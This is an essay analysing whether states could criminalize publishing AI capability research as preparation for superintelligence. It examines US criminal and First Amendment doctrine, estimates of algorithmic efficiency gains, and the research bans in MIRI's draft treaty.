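# Criminalizing the publication of AI capability research as preparation for superintelligence

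## What it would mean to punish a paper as preparation

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and legislators want to make building it illegal because they fear that people could not control such a system and might not survive it. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it, with penalties comparable to those for illegal nuclear-weapons development, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Such laws mainly target companies and their data centres. But researchers also improve AI by finding and publishing better methods, which raises the question of whether a state could punish publication as a step toward the crime.

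Suppose a researcher works at a university in a country where building superintelligence is a felony. She owns no data centre. She posts a paper online describing a method that halves the cost of training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced in existence. The paper includes the experiments behind the method and some code. She hopes people will use it for medicine and better software, and she has no plans to build anything herself. A year later, nobody has built a superintelligence.

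Her paper is capability-enhancing research, meaning work that makes AI models more able or lets them reach a given ability with fewer resources. Her method halves the training compute needed for a given ability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. She has therefore doubled algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability a method yields per unit of training compute. If a model used to take 10^26 operations to train, a laboratory can now train an equally able one with 5 × 10^25. Or it can use the full 10^26 and get a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^26, assuming the saving holds at larger scale. To estimate how much better that model would be, researchers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

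Because of this arithmetic, some advocates of a halt want to control more than chips. Scher (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and argues that if governments control only compute, progress will continue through the other two. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that has drafted a treaty with controls of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty's commentary suggests that governments could begin with the publication and funding of research.

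Looking at publication is also practical, because anyone can read a paper, while the experiments behind it can leave almost no trace. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

### Four routes to a conviction

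A prosecutor might charge the researcher with attempt, with aiding someone else's offence, with a stand-alone preparatory offence, or with breaking a direct ban on publishing her kind of research. These charges differ largely in their mental element, the state of mind each requires. Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, lists the four mental states in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state criminal law: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Roughly, a person acts with purpose if the result is her aim, and with knowledge if she is practically certain of it. She is reckless if she sees a substantial risk and goes ahead without justification, and negligent if she fails to see a risk she ought to have seen.

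The law ordinarily punishes an unfinished crime as an attempt, but that charge fits the researcher poorly. The prosecution must prove that she intended the crime and took a substantial step toward it that went beyond "mere preparation," in the words of *§ 27.02 General Principles*, a chapter of a criminal-law treatise. Under the Model Penal Code, the step must be part of a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. She has no such plan, so her paper is not a step toward a crime of her own, however much it helps others.

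Another form of attempt in the Code comes a little closer to covering publication. Where a crime consists in causing a particular result, a person can be guilty of attempt if she acts in the belief that the result will follow "without further conduct on his part". If a legislature defined the felony as bringing a superintelligence into existence, a prosecutor would at least have an argument against a researcher who posted her method convinced that some laboratory would use it to build one. But the researcher would have to believe that this *will* happen, and few researchers can be that confident about the influence of their own papers. If the felony is an act, such as "developing" a superintelligence, even this argument is hard to make.

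A charge of aiding treats the builder's act as the main crime. The prosecution must normally prove that the builder committed an offence, that the paper helped, and that the researcher meant it to help (some jurisdictions accept knowledge instead). Someone who posts a method publicly has usually not chosen to help any particular builder, and courts have separate rules for words that assist or incite a crime. The case also cannot begin until someone has built superintelligence or tried to, which is late if the law is meant to stop anyone from getting that far.

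A legislature can avoid these difficulties by writing a preparatory offence, which is a crime defined by an early step toward a harm and complete even if the harm never comes. For example, many American states punish people who possess burglar's tools and intend to use them, whether or not a burglary follows. The legislature chooses both the step and the mental element. It might make it a crime to publish a method that sharply reduces the compute needed to train a frontier model while being reckless about whether someone will use it to build a superintelligence. That would go further than the burglar's tools laws, which require a criminal purpose. The prosecution would need the paper and some evidence that its author saw the risk, and a conscientious discussion of the risks in the paper's final section would supply that evidence.

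A direct ban requires no link to a later crime. The prosecution has to prove that the researcher published the paper, that it falls in the forbidden class and, if the law is carefully written, that she knew what it contained. It doesn't matter whether she hoped the work would help medicine. A country that joined the draft treaty might well choose this form. Scher notes that the draft requires only that each party "prohibits and prevents" the restricted research, but he thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

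So the preparatory offence and the direct ban describe what she did much better than attempt and aiding do. They are also much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because they punish the act of publishing.

### The American free-speech tests

How serious that challenge is depends on the country. American law protects publication unusually strongly. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and how strictly courts apply it depends on whether a law blocks publication or punishes it afterwards, what the law targets, and how clearly it is written.

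Lawyers distinguish prior restraint from subsequent punishment by timing. A prior restraint is an order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. The researcher faces one if a judge forbids her to post her paper, or if she must first submit the manuscript to an agency for approval. (Pre-publication review of monitored research is one of the 28 verification measures that Scher catalogues.) Subsequent punishment comes after publication, as when the state prosecutes her for posting the paper.

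Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a scheme under which the government would classify AI research as secret, and concludes that it would be a classic prior restraint. To defend classifying a paper, the government would have to show that the paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher's definition of a classic prior restraint includes statutes that prohibit publication, so under that definition the direct ban might have to meet the same standard. Lawyers more often use the term only for orders and licences, and treat a criminal statute as subsequent punishment. The institute's page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the work as a starting point on a topic outside the supervising team's expertise.

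Calling the ban subsequent punishment would not make it constitutional, because courts also consider whether a law is content-based, meaning that it singles out speech for what it communicates. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (June 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the general principle that content-based laws targeting protected speech are presumptively unconstitutional and survive only if they satisfy strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A ban on papers about cheaper training methods is plainly content-based, since an official has to read a paper to find out whether it breaks the law.

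Preventing human extinction is presumably a compelling interest. The government would also have to explain why limits on chips, on large training runs or on the builders themselves would not serve that interest with less damage to speech, which would be harder. Scher's argument that compute controls fail when used alone is the beginning of an answer, but he makes it as a point about treaty design, and a court would want evidence about the particular class of papers.

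Intermediate scrutiny is the milder test, for laws aimed at something other than what the speech says. The Texas law in *Paxton*, which made some websites check their visitors' ages, passed it. As the law firm Hogan Lovells reports, the justices asked whether the law advanced important interests unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. (Speech that the First Amendment does not protect at all, such as obscenity, gets only rational-basis review, the U.S. Supreme Court noted; that test asks for little more than a legitimate aim and a sensible connection to it.)

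The standard version of the milder test for conduct with an expressive side comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, quotes its four conditions. The rule must lie within the government's constitutional power and further an important or substantial interest. The government's reason for the rule must have nothing to do with silencing anyone, and any side effect on speech must go no further than that reason requires.

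A cap on the size of training runs would probably pass. It might keep the researcher from testing her method at full scale, and so from writing a better paper, but that effect would be incidental. A publication ban would have trouble meeting the third condition because it produces safety only by keeping readers from learning something. It is difficult to call that unrelated to expression, even though the government could truthfully say that its interest is safety and that it doesn't object to her ideas.

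A recent ruling suggests that a legislature would struggle to avoid First Amendment scrutiny by classifying the publication of a method as conduct, a form of "preparation" that happens to involve words. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided 8 to 1 in March 2026, Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors as a rule about professional conduct that burdened speech only incidentally. Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected that description as applied to talk therapy, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's alert *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). "The First Amendment is no word game," he wrote, as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*. But Gorsuch also stressed that Colorado's law censored speech by viewpoint, as SCOTUSblog explains. A ban on publishing training methods would cover a whole subject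 without taking a side in an argument, so the government would start from a somewhat better position than Colorado did.

Two further doctrines concern how a law is written. A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loosely worded that officials can choose whom to prosecute. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the government may legitimately forbid. A court can strike down an overbroad law even when a narrower one could have covered the defendant's conduct.

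According to the commentary on the draft treaty, a prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", along with research that might make them more capable. A lot of computer science *might* do that, including a cleaner dataset, a debugging tool, or a theorem about optimization. Scher deliberately leaves open where the boundary should run, which is reasonable in a paper about verification, but a criminal statute must define it. Requiring purpose or knowledge would help narrow the statute, but it wouldn't settle which papers the statute covers.

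### Why a methods paper counts as speech

All of these tests apply only if the paper is speech. One might argue that it isn't, because a training method is closer to a recipe than to an opinion, and most of its readers are engineers who want to run it.

The usual authority on the other side is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Data firms bought Vermont pharmacies' records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and leased reports on them to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used the reports to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale of the records and their use for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let others, such as researchers, use them. The state argued that it was regulating conduct, or a commodity, rather than speech, and it lost. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six justices, said that creating and spreading information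 "are speech" under the First Amendment, and that facts are the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge.

If a table of prescriptions counts as speech, a paper explaining a training method does so more easily. Kennedy also thought it significant that Vermont was restricting information already in private hands, and the researcher's method is in private hands too.

*Sorrell* is less sweeping than that one sentence suggests, however. Vermont asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, and the U.S. Supreme Court found no need to decide whether to grant one. The law failed because it burdened particular content and particular speakers, and it would have failed for that reason even if the records were a mere commodity. Vermont also feared that salespeople would persuade doctors, and Kennedy answered that fear of persuasion is no lawful ground for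 silencing anyone. A government that bans publishing a training method fears instead that readers will use it to build something. *Sorrell* helps the researcher invoke the First Amendment, but leaves much undecided about how far it would protect her.

Scholars differ on how settled even that is. Ram holds that a rule aimed at the content of scientific publications is presumptively unconstitutional and already subject to strict scrutiny. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* is more cautious and finds little judicial authority on the right to communicate scientific results. The two positions are compatible because the general rules plainly favor protection, but judges have seldom had to apply them to a scientific paper that the government considered dangerous.

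What she posts also matters. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them, read them and argue about them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, which instruct a machine but are almost meaningless to a human reader. They also think courts may give research in a commercial setting less protection than academic research. On that view, our researcher is in the strongest position available, much stronger than that of a company engineer who uploads a trained model.

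### Doing the research and publishing it

It is unsettled whether the Constitution protects the experiments a researcher runs before writing a paper. Delgado (1983) reported that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin had predicted that the Supreme Court would rule within ten years on the freedom to do research, but the ruling did not come. According to *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, the justices have never squarely addressed the question.

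McDonald describes two camps in the older literature. One argued that the First Amendment covers research because research is an essential precondition of scientific speech, since without experiments there are no results to publish. The other replied that nobody could fairly derive such a principle from the Court's decisions. The reply has some force, because nearly everything is a precondition of some speech, and a right to do whatever one later wants to write about would have no obvious limit.

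Ram proposes a way between them. She accepts that running an experiment is not inherently expressive, but she would judge a regulation of it by the government's aim. A rule is presumptively valid if it aims to prevent harm from the way scientists work, as rules protecting human subjects do, and presumptively invalid if it aims to stop certain knowledge from coming into existence. Her test changes *O'Brien* only by requiring that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing the *production of knowledge*. It is a scholar's proposal and does not bind courts.

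Applied to AI, Ram's test separates activities that look alike from outside. A giant training run may be dangerous because of the model it produces, so a cap on such runs is meant to prevent a harmful product. A small experiment on eight chips produces no dangerous model. The only reason to forbid it is that someone might learn how to train models more cheaply, and that purpose fails Ram's test. Defenders of a ban would answer that they object only to the machine that others will build with the knowledge, not to the knowledge itself. Whether that answer works depends on how closely the method is connected to the machine, which is partly a question of fact.

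If experiments have no constitutional protection, a government that cannot punish the researcher for her paper could instead make her experiments a crime and leave publication legal. Her paper would then be evidence for the prosecution, because it describes what she ran and on how many chips. Scher suggests monitoring public AI research to catch people who break the rules openly. Researchers would soon learn to keep such results to themselves, which would achieve much of what a publication ban is for. This approach would not reach a theorist who works out a better training method on paper and never runs it.

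## How much a published method helps someone build a stronger model

A law that punishes publishing a methods paper as preparation for superintelligence is based on the assumption that such papers bring superintelligence closer. Some published methods have clearly helped other people build stronger models. It is harder to tell how much later those models would have arrived without the papers, and that delay is all a ban could gain. The 2017 Transformer paper, the 2022 Chinchilla paper and DeepSeek's reports of 2024 and 2025 are useful cases to examine because each disclosed a lot and attracted attention.

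### The Transformer

Before 2017, most language software used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot do the steps simultaneously. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Transformer, a network that has no recurrence. It compares every token (a word or a piece of one) with the other tokens in an operation called attention, and during training it can process a whole passage in parallel.

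"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper in which a team mostly at Google introduced the transformer, disclosed nearly everything an engineer would need to rebuild the model. It contains the equations, the number and width of the layers, the optimizer settings, the hardware and the training times, and the team also released its code. The larger version of the model took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. In English-to-German translation, it beat the best previous system, a combination of several models, with less than a third of the training compute.

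Google's rivals quickly adopted the Transformer design. OpenAI built GPT-2 on it by 2019. In early 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues) listed Transformers with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute was saved by switching from LSTMs, a standard kind of recurrent network, to Transformers. They trained small models of both kinds. The Transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so the advantage grew with scale. Extending that trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that Transformers needed 352 times less compute. The research group Epoch AI, in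 *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects that the method extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

Even with a large discount, "Attention Is All You Need" advanced the frontier, probably by more than any other language-model paper of its decade. But its importance would have been hard to predict. The paper focused on translation and proposed future work on images, audio and video. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose value depends on scale may look modest in small experiments. A censor reading the manuscript in 2017 would have had little evidence of its importance, and so would a jury deciding whether the researchers were reckless about superintelligence.

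### Chinchilla and the value of a ratio

The Chinchilla paper is a cleaner test, because most of what it contributed was a ratio. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into size: with ten times the budget, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, so about 3.2 times each. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter.

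They tested the advice against Gopher, a model that DeepMind had already trained:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

The rule of thumb implies that Chinchilla took slightly more compute to train than Gopher, but the team calculated that both used about 5.76 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run. The team had changed the optimizer and a few other details too, and had only these two large runs to compare, so the ratio may not explain the whole improvement.

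Anyone can apply the result. If the number of training tokens D is 20 times the number of parameters N, then the compute C is 120N², and the best model size is the square root of C/120. That gives 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla's budget, and about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens for a run of 10^26 operations. A discovery like this would be very hard to suppress once it was in use, because a company would reveal the ratio just by announcing the size of its model and the amount of training text.

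Gundlach and colleagues estimate that adopting Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets. But they assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, and for many models nobody outside the company knows which ratio the developer used. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal choice, but adds that developers now deliberately use many more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

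The influence of the older, mistaken advice is easier to see. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many large models of the period were trained on about 300 billion tokens, in line with Kaplan's paper and the example of GPT-3. One published result therefore led well-funded laboratories to waste compute for about two years, until another corrected it. If a censor had blocked Kaplan's paper as dangerous in 2020, the field might have advanced faster.

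### DeepSeek's reports

The Chinese company DeepSeek published many engineering details in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), including the model's design, low-precision arithmetic, communication between machines and advice for chip designers. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, the company trained V3 in 55 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips at an estimated cost of $5.6 million, and the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

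DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which makes a model cheaper to run, in its V2 report of May 2024 and used it again in V3 that December. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from February 2025 by outside researchers about fitting the same component into other Transformer models. These papers prove that people read the reports closely, but not that a leading laboratory trained a stronger model as a result. A company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

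The reports also fit what people already knew about how much compute training takes. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies existing formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This suggests that DeepSeek did very good engineering within the limits those formulas describe.

### How fast training gets cheaper

A single paper is weak evidence of how much new methods help in general, so several groups have tried to measure the combined effect of all improvements in method. Their estimates differ greatly, mostly because the groups measured different things.

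The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. They modified the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, then fitted the rate of increase to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to a threefold gain each year. According to Epoch AI's review, one weakness is that the model treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argues that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

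*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. Those gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year, with a range of 1 to 50 because the three families disagree. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a factor of about twenty, while the two older families imply four or five.

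The largest estimates are for catching up to capabilities that other models already have. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach such a capability falls. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty.) The paper fits a line through the most compute-efficient models at each capability level from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives a sixteenfold reduction a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgment gives sixtyfold. His forecast for the following year is lower, at about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, and Epoch AI found that the approach occasionally produces absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

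Gundlach and colleagues tested known innovations one at a time and added up the efficiency gains, which came to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers and adopting Chinchilla's ratio account for 88 percent of the gain. Most of the other changes each saved less than a third of the compute, and their effects overlapped. One set of improvements produced a 7.9-fold gain in combination, when multiplying their individual gains would have given 21.7-fold.

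A recent experiment suggests that better methods have contributed less to pretraining progress than better data. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models on every pairing of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The researchers caution that clean data probably matters less for large models, and that many recipe changes were valuable because they made very large runs possible.

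The table applies each rate to a fixed cap on training compute.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast (recipes and data together) | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | depends on scale | 4.4× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | about 1.8–6× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6× | 1–50× | 36× |
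| MIRI (catching up only) | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) | 256–3,600× |

Suppose governments forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a cap similar to the one in the draft treaty. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap would do the work of 3 × 10^24 of today's operations after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two. To keep the same real limit after two years, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23. This strengthens Scher's case for controlling research as well as chips. The MIRI figures relate to a slightly different worry, that people with modest hardware will soon be able to reproduce what the leaders have already built.

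But a cap might slow the improvements as well. If the big gains come from methods that work better at larger scale, people who can't scale up won't see those gains grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only once there is enough compute to exploit it. But it also notes that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale *because* compute was growing, in which case they might look for a different kind under a cap. Epoch AI also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. I think that should make a government reluctant to rely on a cap alone.

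### What laboratories keep to themselves

A publication ban can only stop what people would otherwise publish, and the leading companies already hold a lot back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

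The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some of what the company held back did not concern better methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions results that made Google's own models look bad and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. It is unclear whether the same rules apply in 2026. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* recounts a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors, but that report concerns staff and priorities rather than publication rules.

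Physicists withheld fission papers around 1940 because they feared what an enemy would do with them. DeepMind's reported motive for withholding research is competition, but this would similarly limit what a publication ban could change. The ban would mainly restrict universities and companies that still publish, while the strongest laboratories kept using methods they had never meant to share.

### What others rediscover

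Secrecy has not given these laboratories long leads. OpenAI described the training of o1, its first reasoning model, only in outline. DeepSeek released R1 within months of o1, in January 2025, and *LLMs4All* reports that its reasoning performance was on a par with o1's. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the top ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. The top model was therefore about four months of progress ahead of the tenth.

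A publication ban would not stop developers from discovering methods independently, hiring people who already know them, or studying products on sale. It also would not stop distillation, which means training a new model on an older one's output. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

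Other researchers would probably have rediscovered the Transformer too. "Attention Is All You Need" cites three other designs that were also meant to reduce step-by-step computation, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, and attention was already a common addition to recurrent networks. Several groups were close to a similar design. The case for a ban depends heavily on whether one of them would have reached it six months later or five years later, and I don't see how anyone could settle that.

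AI systems now do part of this work too. The Dwarkesh Podcast article credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error, by changing the filter, training a small model and checking whether it does better. If a company's own models find an improvement that way, the company can use it without anyone writing a paper. The company may still need more compute to get the full benefit, for the reason given in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

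### How much progress a ban could affect

Nobody has measured what share of progress spreads through papers. The nearest evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It splits each model's benchmark performance into the effects of training compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder particular to that model. The release-date effect captures improvements that the whole field shares. Over the period, these raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. The training compute of the top-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold in the same period, and compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

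Taken at face value, this leaves 10 to 20 percent for shared methods, company secrets and everything else combined. That may be too low, because the 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates how fast compute grew at the frontier. The best model in the study's first period is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Methods matter more in a different calculation, based on the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite in the compute used for notable models. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, it supplies about 44 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Mertens and colleagues found that shared and proprietary techniques mattered about equally for smaller, efficient models. If the same split holds at the frontier, shared progress is a little over 20 percent of the total.

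As long as compute keeps growing, a perfectly enforced ban could plausibly affect between a tenth and a quarter of frontier progress. This is a rough ceiling, since shared progress also includes progress that spreads through job moves, products and rediscovery. It includes better data too, so a ban that covered training methods but not datasets would miss much of it.

Publication could account for more of AI progress if governments had already frozen training compute, as the ban's supporters want. Nearly all remaining progress would then come from methods and data, and the shared portion might be half of it. Publication would matter most to a small or secret group of builders, who have no proprietary methods of their own. But stopping most publication would only slow them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, and concludes that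 they eventually do so unless shared progress falls to zero.

The university researcher's method, which halved the cost of training, beats most of the individual innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a prosecutor could fairly call it important. But at the rate given in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the field ordinarily makes the same gain in about eight months. Suppressing her method would delay the field by at most that long, and by less if somebody else was close to the same idea.

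The largest unknown is how close someone else would be to finding the same method. The evidence that laboratories quickly rediscover each other's secrets comes from a period when they were all building on the same open literature, including the Transformer paper. After ten years of a ban, rivals would have much less knowledge in common, and rediscovery might take far longer than it took DeepSeek to match o1.

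## The draft treaty that would forbid publishing capability research

MIRI has written two versions of its treaty, and both would ban publishing some AI research. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The second is the November 2025 draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both are samples for governments to rewrite. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* says, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law."

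Both versions prohibit developing artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, member states must also prohibit "activities that materially advance toward ASI". The definition of dangerous activities includes "precursor steps", which preparatory offences also cover. Member states are to assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorization intends to create superintelligence, but the drafts don't tell them to assume this about someone who publishes a paper.

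### Why the drafters want more than compute caps

The treaty's main limits apply to training compute. Governments must forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval, and smaller ones need none. For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10^23 operations. The commentary compares these caps to the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

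Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that a cluster of this size could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The two rules therefore support each other, because anyone with too few chips to be monitored would need a very long time to train a forbidden model.

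But they support each other only while training methods stay the same. The drafters assume that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a training job that takes 16 H100s today would take about five next year and less than one after three years. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the gains held at small scale, home computers could therefore do the same job after roughly three and a half to five years, and governments would have to monitor them. According to the November draft's commentary, governments probably could not do this, and it would be morally undesirable anyway.

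The drafters also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. An approach quite unlike deep learning might also need far fewer chips, in which case the rules on chips would achieve little.

### Miotti's alternative

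A treaty could instead respond to better methods by lowering the cap, as Miotti (2023) does in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft bans AI systems above 10^24 operations and has governments regulate those above 10^21. Our university researcher's paper closely fits the draft's definition of "algorithmic improvement", which is an advance in algorithms, architectures or techniques that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that improves its capabilities.

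Miotti defines the term but never uses it. No article restricts algorithmic improvement or its publication, so researchers could publish freely unless their own country adopted stricter rules, which the treaty allows. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute cap, recognizing that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve.

The burden would fall on people who train models, and it would grow as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep the same real limit. Sixteen H100s can reach the lower cap in a week. Miotti's treaty would therefore eventually require governments to watch the owners of fairly small computers, while MIRI's would require them to watch researchers from the start.

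MIRI's argument is stronger for a longer halt, and its drafters want one that could last decades. During a pause of three or four years, governments could keep lowering the cap instead, and a ban on research would be much harder to justify.

### What counts as Restricted Research

Both drafts put the ban in Article VIII, which lists classes of Restricted Research. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft has five classes, and the November draft has four, most of them worded more narrowly.

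| Subject | Book-site draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that raises capabilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed |
| Distributed training | All of it, plus training methods optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that specifically evade the compute caps |
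| Other kinds of AI | All "paradigms beyond machine learning" | No separate class, but restricted if the research falls into one of the others |
| Making AI chips | Advances in fabrication | The same |
| Designing AI chips | More powerful or more efficient designs | The same |
| Specific applications, such as medicine | No exemption in this article | "permitted and encouraged" if they do not advance general capabilities |

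The book-site draft clearly covers the researcher's paper, because her method makes AI more efficient to develop and the draft sets no minimum size for an improvement. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes architectures, optimizers, data curation and training algorithms, but leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

Under the November draft, she could reasonably argue that her method does not achieve a dramatic reduction, since it is worth only about eight months of ordinary progress. But under the commentary's wording, the ban covers all research that might make training more efficient. An official relying on the article and another relying on the commentary could reach opposite conclusions about her paper.

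This conflict is hard to fix with better drafting. If efficiency improves through many modest steps, a ban must cover those steps to stop the improvement, which would make it very broad. The narrower wording works better if a few large innovations account for most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, though officials might not recognize those innovations in time.

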